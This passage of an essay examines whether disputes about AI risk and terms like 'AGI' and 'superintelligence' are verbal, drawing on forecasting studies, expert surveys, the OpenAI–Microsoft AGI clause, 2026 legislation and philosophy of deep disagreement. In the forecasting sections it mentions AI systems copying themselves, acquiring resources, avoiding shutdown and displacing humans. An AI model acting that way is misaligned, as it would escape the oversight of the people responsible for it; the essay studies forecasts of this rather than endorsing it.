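Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap and found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides hadn't understood each other. In a survey at the end, both sides listed the best arguments for each position, and the lists largely matched. One concerned participant, summarising the case against their own side, wrote that many arguments for existential risk rely on "vague, ambiguous concepts (like 'intelligence')". So at least some participants knew about the kind of problem Müller and Cannon raised. But the matching lists are better evidence that both sides knew the arguments than that they meant the same things by them.

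Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%.

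Yet the answer would resolve little of the disagreement. A sceptic whom the report calls Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. If it didn't, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would drop to 19.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the two outcomes by how likely the pair thought each was, and calculated that the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

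Even a carefully worded question left room for different readings. One sceptic pointed out that an AI might only just have all three abilities, and could have them without harming anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when people forecast whether an AI will resist being shut down, those who expect dangerous AI may picture a system defying powerful governments, while those who don't may picture something harmless that technically meets the criteria. If so, some of the disagreement over what such a result would mean is verbal, despite the shared definition.

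### What happens after AI becomes powerful

The groups' long-term expectations explained much more. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that powerful AI, as defined, would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If an existential catastrophe can happen only after somebody builds powerful AI, then

chance of catastrophe given powerful AI = chance of catastrophe / chance of powerful AI.

Dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by its forecast that powerful AI will exist by 2100 gives the chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. This is about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% / 90%) and about 23% for the concerned group (20% / 88%). If the sceptics adopted the other group's 88% forecast and changed nothing else, they would still put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.12%. Different forecasts of whether powerful AI will exist by 2100 therefore explain almost none of the gap.

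The calculation is only illustrative, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. People could also cause a catastrophe with weaker AI. The groups could expect powerful AI in different decades, which may explain some of the difference between 0.13% and 23%. If it arrived in 2035, there would be 65 years in which things could go wrong before 2100, but only five if it arrived in 2095.

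The argument for catastrophe begins with people building very capable systems, and on this definition of "capable" the two groups agreed about that step. But the sceptics expected much less to follow from it. Asked when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

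The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because the tasks that powerful AI still couldn't do might include some of the most important ones, and because robots would probably take longer to develop than software. People might also decide not to use the technology, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the sceptics.

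They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals. The sceptics mostly accepted that such goals were possible, but saw no compelling reason to think them much more likely than others. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but wouldn't bother to hunt to extinction. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need to hate us to be dangerous, because almost any goal would be easier to achieve with our resources and without our interference. This is the difference between the possibility and serious-chance readings of the orthogonality thesis, and the two groups stated it without needing the word "intelligence".

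The sceptics expected society to notice the danger and react in time, while the concerned group expected competition to make developers careless.

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something smarter. Defining "extraordinary" wouldn't help much, because the groups would still disagree about which precedents to trust. The sceptics relied on how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group on how many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Whether these starting points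 are hinge commitments is a separate question.

Shared definitions did not resolve the dispute between these two groups over existential catastrophe. Once the definitions were shared, any dispute over whether AI will become very capable turned out to be about what would happen once it did. The forecasts are from 2023, and many participants may have changed their minds since, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the groups at the time.

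### Did the groups agree about the next thousand years?

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these happening in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that even some sceptics see "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years".

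Both the outcome and the period had changed, so the result does not show that the groups had agreed all along and only needed a better definition of "catastrophe". Intermediate questions help to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Outcome | Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
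| AI kills over 60% of people within five years | By 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the wider set | By 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the wider set | Next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The wider set of outcomes reduced the ratio between the groups' forecasts for the period before 2100 from 167 to less than 5, but increased the gap from 20 percentage points to 27. The gap is probably the better guide for deciding how much to spend on preventing these outcomes. Only the longer period brought the groups closer on both measures.

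That effect comes from different beliefs about timing, not from the meaning of a word. The concerned group gave these outcomes a 35% chance before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the rest of the thousand years. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. (The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.) The two groups would give very different answers to someone who asked whether AI threatens her grandchildren.

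The groups were also worried about different outcomes. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02% for the sceptics. But the sceptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in well-being by then, compared with 2% for the concerned group. So the similar totals of 30% and 40% cover quite different forecasts, as Carla and Dev's shared date for AGI did.

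The sceptics' comments do suggest one verbal dispute. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and Blake objected to the labels because he considered himself concerned too. If one of these sceptics says that AI is a serious risk and a concerned participant says that sceptics don't take it seriously, they may disagree only about whether "serious" describes how likely a disaster is or how much people should do about it. Another sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A concerned participant could agree with that and still disagree about the probability.

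### Complaints about the wording

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary complained that parts of the report focused on extinction. This reader largely shared the concerned group's forecasts, but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Arguing that it is difficult to kill everyone would do little to reassure such a person, because most of the outcomes they fear would leave survivors. The groups were still far apart on how likely AI was to kill over 60% of people, which partly answers the complaint.

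The same reader had a stronger objection to the question about when AI would displace humans as the primary force. The reader asked whether it would count if people followed the advice of AI systems that truly represented their interests, gradually enhanced themselves until they became artificial intelligences, or chose AI successors that shared their values. Two forecasters who both expected nearly everyone to follow AI advice by 2150 could give different answers, one "2150" and the other "never". So some of the 405 years between the groups' medians may be verbal. The reader suggested asking instead when AI would be as far ahead of people in ability as people are of field mice.

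The institute acknowledged that its definition of an AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad, and listed the effect of better definitions as a question for further research. The main result doesn't depend on this question, though, because the two groups disagreed most about human extinction, and nobody is likely to be confused about what that means.

### Other evidence on what divides the sides

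The sceptics in the collaboration had studied the case for AI risk closely, but many AI researchers haven't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, and defined AGI for all of them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field asked how well they knew instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it at least fairly well.

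Experts who knew safety research were less likely to dismiss the risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than ourselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be partly true, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, and only about a tenth of those invited took part. Reading a short article barely changed participants' opinions, and in the collaboration, 80 hours of work barely changed the sceptics' opinions. People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. In the survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

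The experts' answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Experts who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that we can always turn them off. The second claim contains none of the disputed words, so the clusters probably differ about how AI systems will behave as well as what to call them.

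Public arguments about AI usually take place without shared definitions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. A revised version from September 2026, covering episodes up to March of that year, used the models to break each argument into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. It then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, including those by people who had never met, and looked for where each disagreement started. On average, 40.1% of these starting points were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about facts and 11.1% about values, leaving about 4% for definitions.

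This doesn't mean that 4% of the disputes were verbal, because Koçak and colleagues count only incompatible claims about the same proposition, and in a simple verbal dispute the two sides are talking about different propositions. The models would record no disagreement if they detected this, and otherwise would probably record one about causes or forecasts. Two reviewers checked how well the models had extracted the arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but that check didn't cover how the models sorted the disagreements.

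In one pair, for example, LeCun argued that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that developers can manage them by improving AI gradually. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, argued that nobody can guarantee its safety permanently. The models classified these conclusions as incompatible. But LeCun could agree that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee, just as airlines manage the risk of crashes without being able to guarantee that no plane will ever crash. The dispute is partly verbal, because the two apply different standards of control. But they also disagree about whether people could recover from a serious failure, which Koçak and colleagues identify as one of the roots of the dispute.

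"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agreed on precautions in a joint statement in November 2025 but not on the odds, much as the sceptic wanted the same policies whether the odds were 1% or 25%. Some of the two sides' earlier arguments may have been verbal, but the statement can't show how many because it was written to list points of agreement.

None of these projects measured how often disputes about AI risk are verbal. The adversarial collaboration couldn't have done so, because the organisers chose the sceptics for their low forecasts of extinction, a clearly defined event. People who disagreed with the concerned group only about words would have given higher forecasts, so they wouldn't have qualified as sceptics. To measure how common verbal disputes are, researchers could recruit pairs of people who disagree about a sentence such as "AGI will be dangerous", without first defining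 its terms. They could then ban the words "AGI" and "dangerous", ask both people to forecast the same list of concrete events, and count the pairs who no longer disagreed.

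## When is it worth arguing about the word itself?

Two people might agree on every forecast about an AI system and still argue about whether to call it "AGI". Their dispute would be verbal, but they might be right to continue it. If a contract, a law or a habit attaches consequences to the word, whoever decides what it covers also decides when those consequences apply.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie are making chili for a party. They have both tasted it and agree about how hot it is, but Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. "Spicy" has no fixed threshold, so each may be right by their own standard. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy. By using the word as they do,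 Oscar and Callie are each proposing a standard for when to stop, and they can't adopt both.

This differs from an argument about how people use a word. In an example from the linguist Chris Barker, a visitor asks what counts as tall in this country, and his host looks across the room and says Feynman is tall. The visitor can already see how tall Feynman is, so he learns only about local usage. If another guest says Feynman isn't tall, a survey could settle the matter. A survey of cooks wouldn't help Oscar and Callie, because they disagree about how to use "spicy" tonight.

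People can also negotiate the meaning of words that don't have a sliding scale. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a heated radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast he was and what he had won. Plunkett and Sundell think the two sides meant different things by "athlete" and disagreed about which meaning suited the list, perhaps because they disagreed about whether horses deserve that honour.

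The word "torture" is more worth arguing about, because its definition affects what a government may do to people. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department formerly required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Two officials using these different definitions could agree about everything waterboarding does to a prisoner and still disagree about whether it is torture.

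In all these cases, clarifying the word shifts the dispute to a different question. Suppose Oscar means "hot enough to notice" and Callie means "hot enough to hurt". Once they say so, they agree about which description fits the chili, but they still have a substantive disagreement about which one they should use to decide when to stop adding spice.

### Would they admit to arguing about words?

Someone who insists that Secretariat was not an athlete will probably say that he is talking about horses, not vocabulary. The philosopher Herman Cappelen has raised this as an objection to Plunkett and Sundell, whose account seems to imply that people are often wrong about the subject of their own arguments.

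Plunkett and Sundell reply that people are often mistaken about how language works. They think it takes a theorist to notice the difference between disagreeing about a shared concept and disagreeing about which concept to use. They also point out that a single exchange can express several disagreements. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), they say the disagreement about the word may not be the most important one, and in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, their response to Cappelen, they add that speakers often rightly care more about the others. For example, a couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Their argument is about Subarus even if they care only about the purchase.

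The second reply is better because it explains why people deny that they are arguing about words. They are thinking about what depends on the word. The first reply could make it too easy to dismiss people's own account of their disagreement. One way to check whether a dispute is about a consequence is to remove the consequence and see whether people keep arguing. If Oscar and Callie run out of chili powder and lose interest in whether the dish is spicy, they were probably negotiating about when to stop adding it. If they keep arguing, they may disagree about something else, or they may be arguing to pass the time.

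Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people can mean the same thing by "cruel" and still disagree about whether cruelty is ever justified. Two librarians can also argue about whether to label a shelf "film" or "cinema" without disagreeing about anything they value. So whether an argument about "AGI" is worth having depends on what people are using the word to decide, and showing that the argument is a metalinguistic negotiation doesn't settle this.

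### A contract that depended on "AGI"

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' announcements. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter had defined AGI in 2018 as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Willison notes that a contract needs a more concrete definition. The charter doesn't specify how to measure the value of work or who should measure it.

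In December 2024 the technology news site *The Information* reported that the companies had agreed on a different test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

The $100 billion profit test doesn't work as an account of general intelligence. A company could make that much from a narrow program that everybody needed, while a system that could do any job might earn very little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. But the contract had to settle when Microsoft's rights would end, and tying that to the investors' returns was reasonable. The test still left room for argument, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits.

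In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. A panel helps when neither side trusts the other to judge, but its members still need to know which sense of "AGI" to apply. In February 2026 the companies announced, "AGI definition and processes are unchanged."

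Two months later they removed the clause. Under the terms announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. Trouble with the definition may therefore not have been the main reason for the change.

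The new terms resemble the method of elimination. The companies stopped using "AGI" and wrote down what each would receive and for how long. Less than five months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Under the terms of October 2025, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, and some of Microsoft's rights would have depended on whether Astra was AGI. Because the new terms don't depend on what AGI is, by September the two companies could disagree about whether Astra qualified without either losing anything under the licence.

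### Two meanings of "superintelligence" in Washington

Lawmakers can also choose what a word means in a law, but their choice binds everyone else. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw superintelligence. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

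This threshold is far below Bostrom's, which requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually every domain of interest. It is closer to what others call AGI. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, a 2025 Senate bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed" human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The same system could therefore count as superintelligence under one bill and only as AGI under the other. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that it covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, but the ban applies much earlier if a system only has to match people.

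The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six such characteristics, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason objects that this would ban existing systems, since the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

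A verbal dispute over "greatly" could have serious consequences, because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Two lawyers could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating progress.

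Reason's dispute with the sponsors is mostly about policy, because both think current models can automate research. Sanders and Casar may intend the ban to cover such models. If so, the name "superintelligence" suggests a narrower ban than the one they propose, but correcting the name wouldn't satisfy Reason. If not, they could raise the threshold without giving up their aim, which Sanders's office describes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as stopping companies from building machines that humans can't control.

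Matching people at many tasks doesn't make a machine uncontrollable, so the part of the definition about disempowering humanity fits this aim better. The sponsors could reply that once anyone can show that a system could disempower humanity, it is too late to ban it. That would give them a reason to set the threshold low, even if that also bans some systems people could control.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports creating an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but he thinks a permanent ban on research into superhuman AI is too broad. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI systems' abilities. He prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority that they could control them.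 Regulators would then have to decide what counts as enough control, which will also be difficult but is the question the sponsors' aim raises.

The second use of the word is much broader. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in everything they write except statutory documents. The order's definition, quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), covers whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence. The law defines that as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives set by people, which seems to include an email spam filter.

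| Use of "superintelligence" | Spam filter | GPT-6 Astra | System far better than people at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Bostrom | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a senator says the government should ban superintelligence, and an official replies that it should put Super Intelligence in every school. If the senator is worried about machines that nobody can control and the official wants software that helps children with fractions, they might agree about every system. The dispute may disappear once they say what they mean.

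Two of Trump's critics know what he means by "super intelligence" and reject his use of the word, so their dispute with him is a metalinguistic negotiation. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would use the term only for a frontier model close to "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Lieu has a practical reason to take part, because people who want to warn about much more capable systems will need another word if "superintelligence" covers spam filters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, says that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, so the government's meaning could still become narrower. In early December some agencies were using both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on the same web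 page.

### Definitions that suit somebody

A definition often helps the person who proposes it. While the AGI clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from an easy test for AGI and Microsoft from a hard one. Marcus wondered whether Huang had a financial motive too. But we can't tell whether a definition is good by knowing who gains from it. A landlord who saves on tax by saying that his attic isn't a bedroom is still right if the ceiling is too low for anyone to stand up.

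Whether a definition is good depends on what it is for. The $100 billion test suited the investors, which was fine in a contract about their returns. But it would have been a poor way to carry out the charter's aim that AGI should benefit everyone, because a system could transform people's lives long before it had earned enough for the investors. This objection would hold even if the companies had chosen the test with the best intentions.

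The White House says that "Super Intelligence" better captures the promise and rapidly advancing capabilities of the technology, which is a promotional reason. Trump called the term "much more accurate". The trouble with it is its breadth, rather than the promotion. It applies equally to a spam filter and to the best model in the world, so it can't describe what is special about either.

A person's interests are still a good reason to look closely at their definition, especially if it keeps changing, as Huang's has. A definition is more reassuring when people with opposite interests accept it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, though their agreement doesn't protect anyone who had no part in it.

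### Sharpen, replace or abandon "AGI"

Some researchers want to make "AGI" more precise. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into ten areas of ability, and Google DeepMind divides it into levels. A precise definition makes claims about AGI testable, and people will probably keep using the term with or without one. But several precise definitions already exist, and choosing among them is a metalinguistic negotiation. Plunkett and Sundell point out that people may judge the same word by different standards in different settings. Forecasters need a threshold that stays fixed for years, while scientists may want one that follows real differences between kinds of mind, so each group could be right to choose a different definition.

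Others propose new terms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that "AGI" had gathered too much science-fiction baggage and hype. He preferred "powerful AI", meaning roughly a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Karnofsky has used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This term emphasizes what matters to most people, but we may not be able to apply it until the change is under way. Whether a system counts as transformative also depends on more than the technology, since a very capable system might change little if governments restricted its use.

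LeCun and several co-authors suggested the term "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in 2026 for a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in human ability. The term avoids LeCun's complaint that human intelligence isn't general. But people would have to agree on what counts as "important", which could be as hard as agreeing on what counts as "general".

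A new word starts without the old one's associations, but it doesn't keep a single meaning for long. "Powerful AI" already has at least two meanings. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 defined it by performance across the economy, while Amodei's definition emphasises expert-level intelligence and long periods of independent work. A system could meet either standard and fail the other, so people who use the term still have to say which definition they mean.

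A third group, which includes the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, would rather drop "AGI". Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field, because the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about what is worth building. They want researchers to state specific goals and accept that there can be several. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further and regard even "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for different technologies. They would instead name the task that a system automates.

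Naming the task works well when only one task is at issue. A hospital buying software to read X-rays doesn't need the word "AGI". Naming tasks works less well for someone worried about a system that combines several abilities, such as doing research, copying itself and persuading people to help it. That person needs either a long description or a short name, and people will soon argue about what the name means.

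Dropping the word would also resolve some disputes more than others. If a researcher uses "AGI" only as shorthand for goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also support, they might have little left to argue about. Bender and Hanna would still disagree with Yudkowsky without the word, because they think talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts from harms companies are causing now.

### Is "AGI" an essentially contested concept?

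Disputes over how to use some words may be impossible to settle. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that people will always dispute the proper use of certain concepts, such as democracy and art, and that they can do so reasonably. He called these concepts essentially contested. He compared them to a sport in which teams play in different styles and no final score decides who the champions are. The supporters of each team argue that theirs plays the game properly and hope to win the others over.

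Gallie gave seven conditions, which "democracy" meets better than "AGI" does.

| Condition | "Democracy" | "AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Yes | For companies that seek it, but others fear it |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as elections and equality | Yes, such as range of skills and speed of learning |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
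| New circumstances can change what counts | Yes | Yes |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends it against them | Yes | Usually |
| All sides look back to a shared example | Yes, a long tradition of popular struggles | Perhaps the human mind, but LeCun denies that it is general |
| Competition between the sides helps to carry on what that example achieved | Arguably | Doubtful |

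Gallie included the last two conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from words that people have simply confused. "AGI" fits these two conditions least well. There is no agreed past example of AGI, and rival definitions have produced better tests but haven't obviously brought people closer to a common ideal.

Two other considerations suggest that "AGI" isn't an essentially contested concept. First, if Irving's comparison with the Bay Area is right, arguments over AGI will fade once a system satisfies every definition. Arguments over an essentially contested concept would continue, because people would still disagree about what was best in it. Second, people are often willing to split "AGI" into several terms. OpenAI and Microsoft did without it altogether, while ARC Prize and Brockman could each keep their own sense and lose very little. Two parties that both claim to be the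 true democrats wouldn't accept "democracy-1" and "democracy-2", since each wants to be the heir to the same tradition.

A few people seem to feel that way about AGI. Brockman has called it a "spiritual concept", and researchers who devoted their careers to it when it was unfashionable may not want the name to go to whichever product sells best. For them, a stipulated definition might not end the argument. "Intelligence" is a better candidate for Gallie's list. Most people accept the human mind as an example of it, but they have long disagreed about whether reasoning, learning, creativity or good judgement matters most in that example. People could therefore keep arguing about whether a machine is *really* intelligent even after they had agreed on what to call AGI.

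## Once the words are settled, is what remains a clash of basic commitments?

Philosophers have described two ways in which two people who agree on what their words mean might still be unable to persuade each other. They might be arguing about a concept so basic that neither can explain it in other words, or they might take different things for granted before they start to reason. The sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk barely converged, even with shared definitions, but most of what divided them looks like an ordinary disagreement about how likely things are. Their disagreement about how far to trust long theoretical arguments comes closest to a clash of basic commitments.

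### When no simpler words are left

The method of elimination works only if people still have words to argue with after they ban the disputed one. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". Two speakers who disagree about whether somebody is tall can't say anything more once they give up the word, even though they may really disagree about the person's height. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. When it happens, failing to restate a disagreement doesn't show that it was verbal.

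English has far more words, but its speakers can also run out of ways to state a disagreement. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about whether it is right to break a promise to do more good elsewhere. They ban "right", and use right-1 for acts that respect certain duties and right-2 for acts with the best results. They agree about which acts are right-1 and which are right-2, but disagree about which kind people ought to do. If they also ban "ought", "should" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement, although neither has changed their mind. Chalmers calls a substantive dispute like this a bedrock dispute, and its underlying concept a bedrock concept.

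Chalmers's other candidates for bedrock concepts include consciousness, existence and perhaps explanation. Two people could agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether it is conscious. But philosophers disagree about which concepts are bedrock. Daniel Dennett held that once we know what a creature can do, such as tell things apart and report on them, no real question about its consciousness remains. If he is right, the dispute about the mouse is verbal. Chalmers thinks it is substantive, but admits he has no foolproof way to identify a bedrock concept.

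Hirsch's test is also unreliable for bedrock concepts. Suppose one community says that only humans are conscious and another says that flies are too. A charitable interpreter would conclude that they mean different things by "conscious" and that both are right. But if consciousness is a bedrock concept, they may mean the same thing, in which case at least one community is badly wrong.

Chalmers thinks it is rarely plausible to defend a dispute against the charge of being verbal by calling its key word bedrock. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine and use but not about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". "AGI", "superintelligence" and "agent" are like "car" in this respect. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced "AGI" with dates and payments, and engineers can ask, without calling a system an agent, what it does when someone revokes its password. "Conscious"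 is a better candidate for bedrock, but the argument for catastrophe doesn't need it. "Ought" is another candidate and may matter more, because Chalmers includes the "ought" in "you ought to believe this", and people disagree about how much weight they ought to give to theoretical arguments about AI.

### When reasons give out

People can also state a disagreement clearly and still be unable to settle it. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, Fogelin (2005) gives the example of two people discussing their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the grocery shop last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can settle this by giving reasons because they share a great deal that neither mentions, such as knowing where the shops are and preferring fresh fish to rotten. People also need shared procedures to settle disagreements. Two baseball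 fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, as long as both trust the record book.

Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between principles that normally stay in the background. In his view, argument can't resolve it, because the two sides lack the common ground that arguing requires. A disagreement can be heated or endless without being deep, since one person may be pig-headed and ignore reasons that he would accept on any other subject.

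One of Fogelin's examples is affirmative action quotas. Opponents object that quotas help some individuals who have suffered no disadvantage and burden others who did nothing wrong. Supporters reply that one group wronged another and owes it redress. The two sides can agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims. Fogelin sees no way to settle that question. The philosopher Larry Wright distinguishes the modest claim that argument can't resolve such disputes from the more radical claim that no rational process can. Godden's *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement* describes cases in which reason helps resolve them.

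Fogelin took his idea from *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notebooks. Wittgenstein observed that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being "exempt from doubt", like the hinges on which a door turns. Many of his examples are ordinary, such as my having two hands or never having been to the moon. Normally, I have no evidence for having hands that is more certain than the fact itself. He thought that two people whose principles can't be reconciled can give each other reasons only up to a point, and that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

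Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, agrees that hinge commitments don't rest on reasons but denies that this makes deep disagreements hopeless. He thinks that all of a person's hinges express one general conviction, that her beliefs are not radically mistaken. Which particular things she takes for granted depends on what else she believes. For example, I don't usually check that I have two hands, but I would if I woke up in hospital after a serious car crash. If space travel were routine, people might have to think about whether they had ever been to the moon.

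On this account, arguing directly against somebody's hinge will fail, but changing the beliefs around it may eventually change the hinge. Pritchard calls this a "side-on" approach. He thinks people always have some common ground to start from, because they couldn't understand each other if their hinges were completely different. This is true, but the common ground may not be relevant to their dispute. For example, both sides in the dispute over quotas are certain that they have hands, but that doesn't help them resolve it.

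### Is a clash of hinges partly about meaning?

A bedrock dispute is one that people can't put in simpler words, while a deep disagreement is one they can't settle with reasons. Chalmers warns against confusing the two, since someone may be unable to argue for a belief that uses only ordinary concepts. "The world usually changes slowly," for example, has no unusual words in it. But hinges are harder to separate from meanings than this suggests. According to Fogelin, Wittgenstein was inclined to call hinges rules, and a rule for testing things can look very like a rule for using a word.

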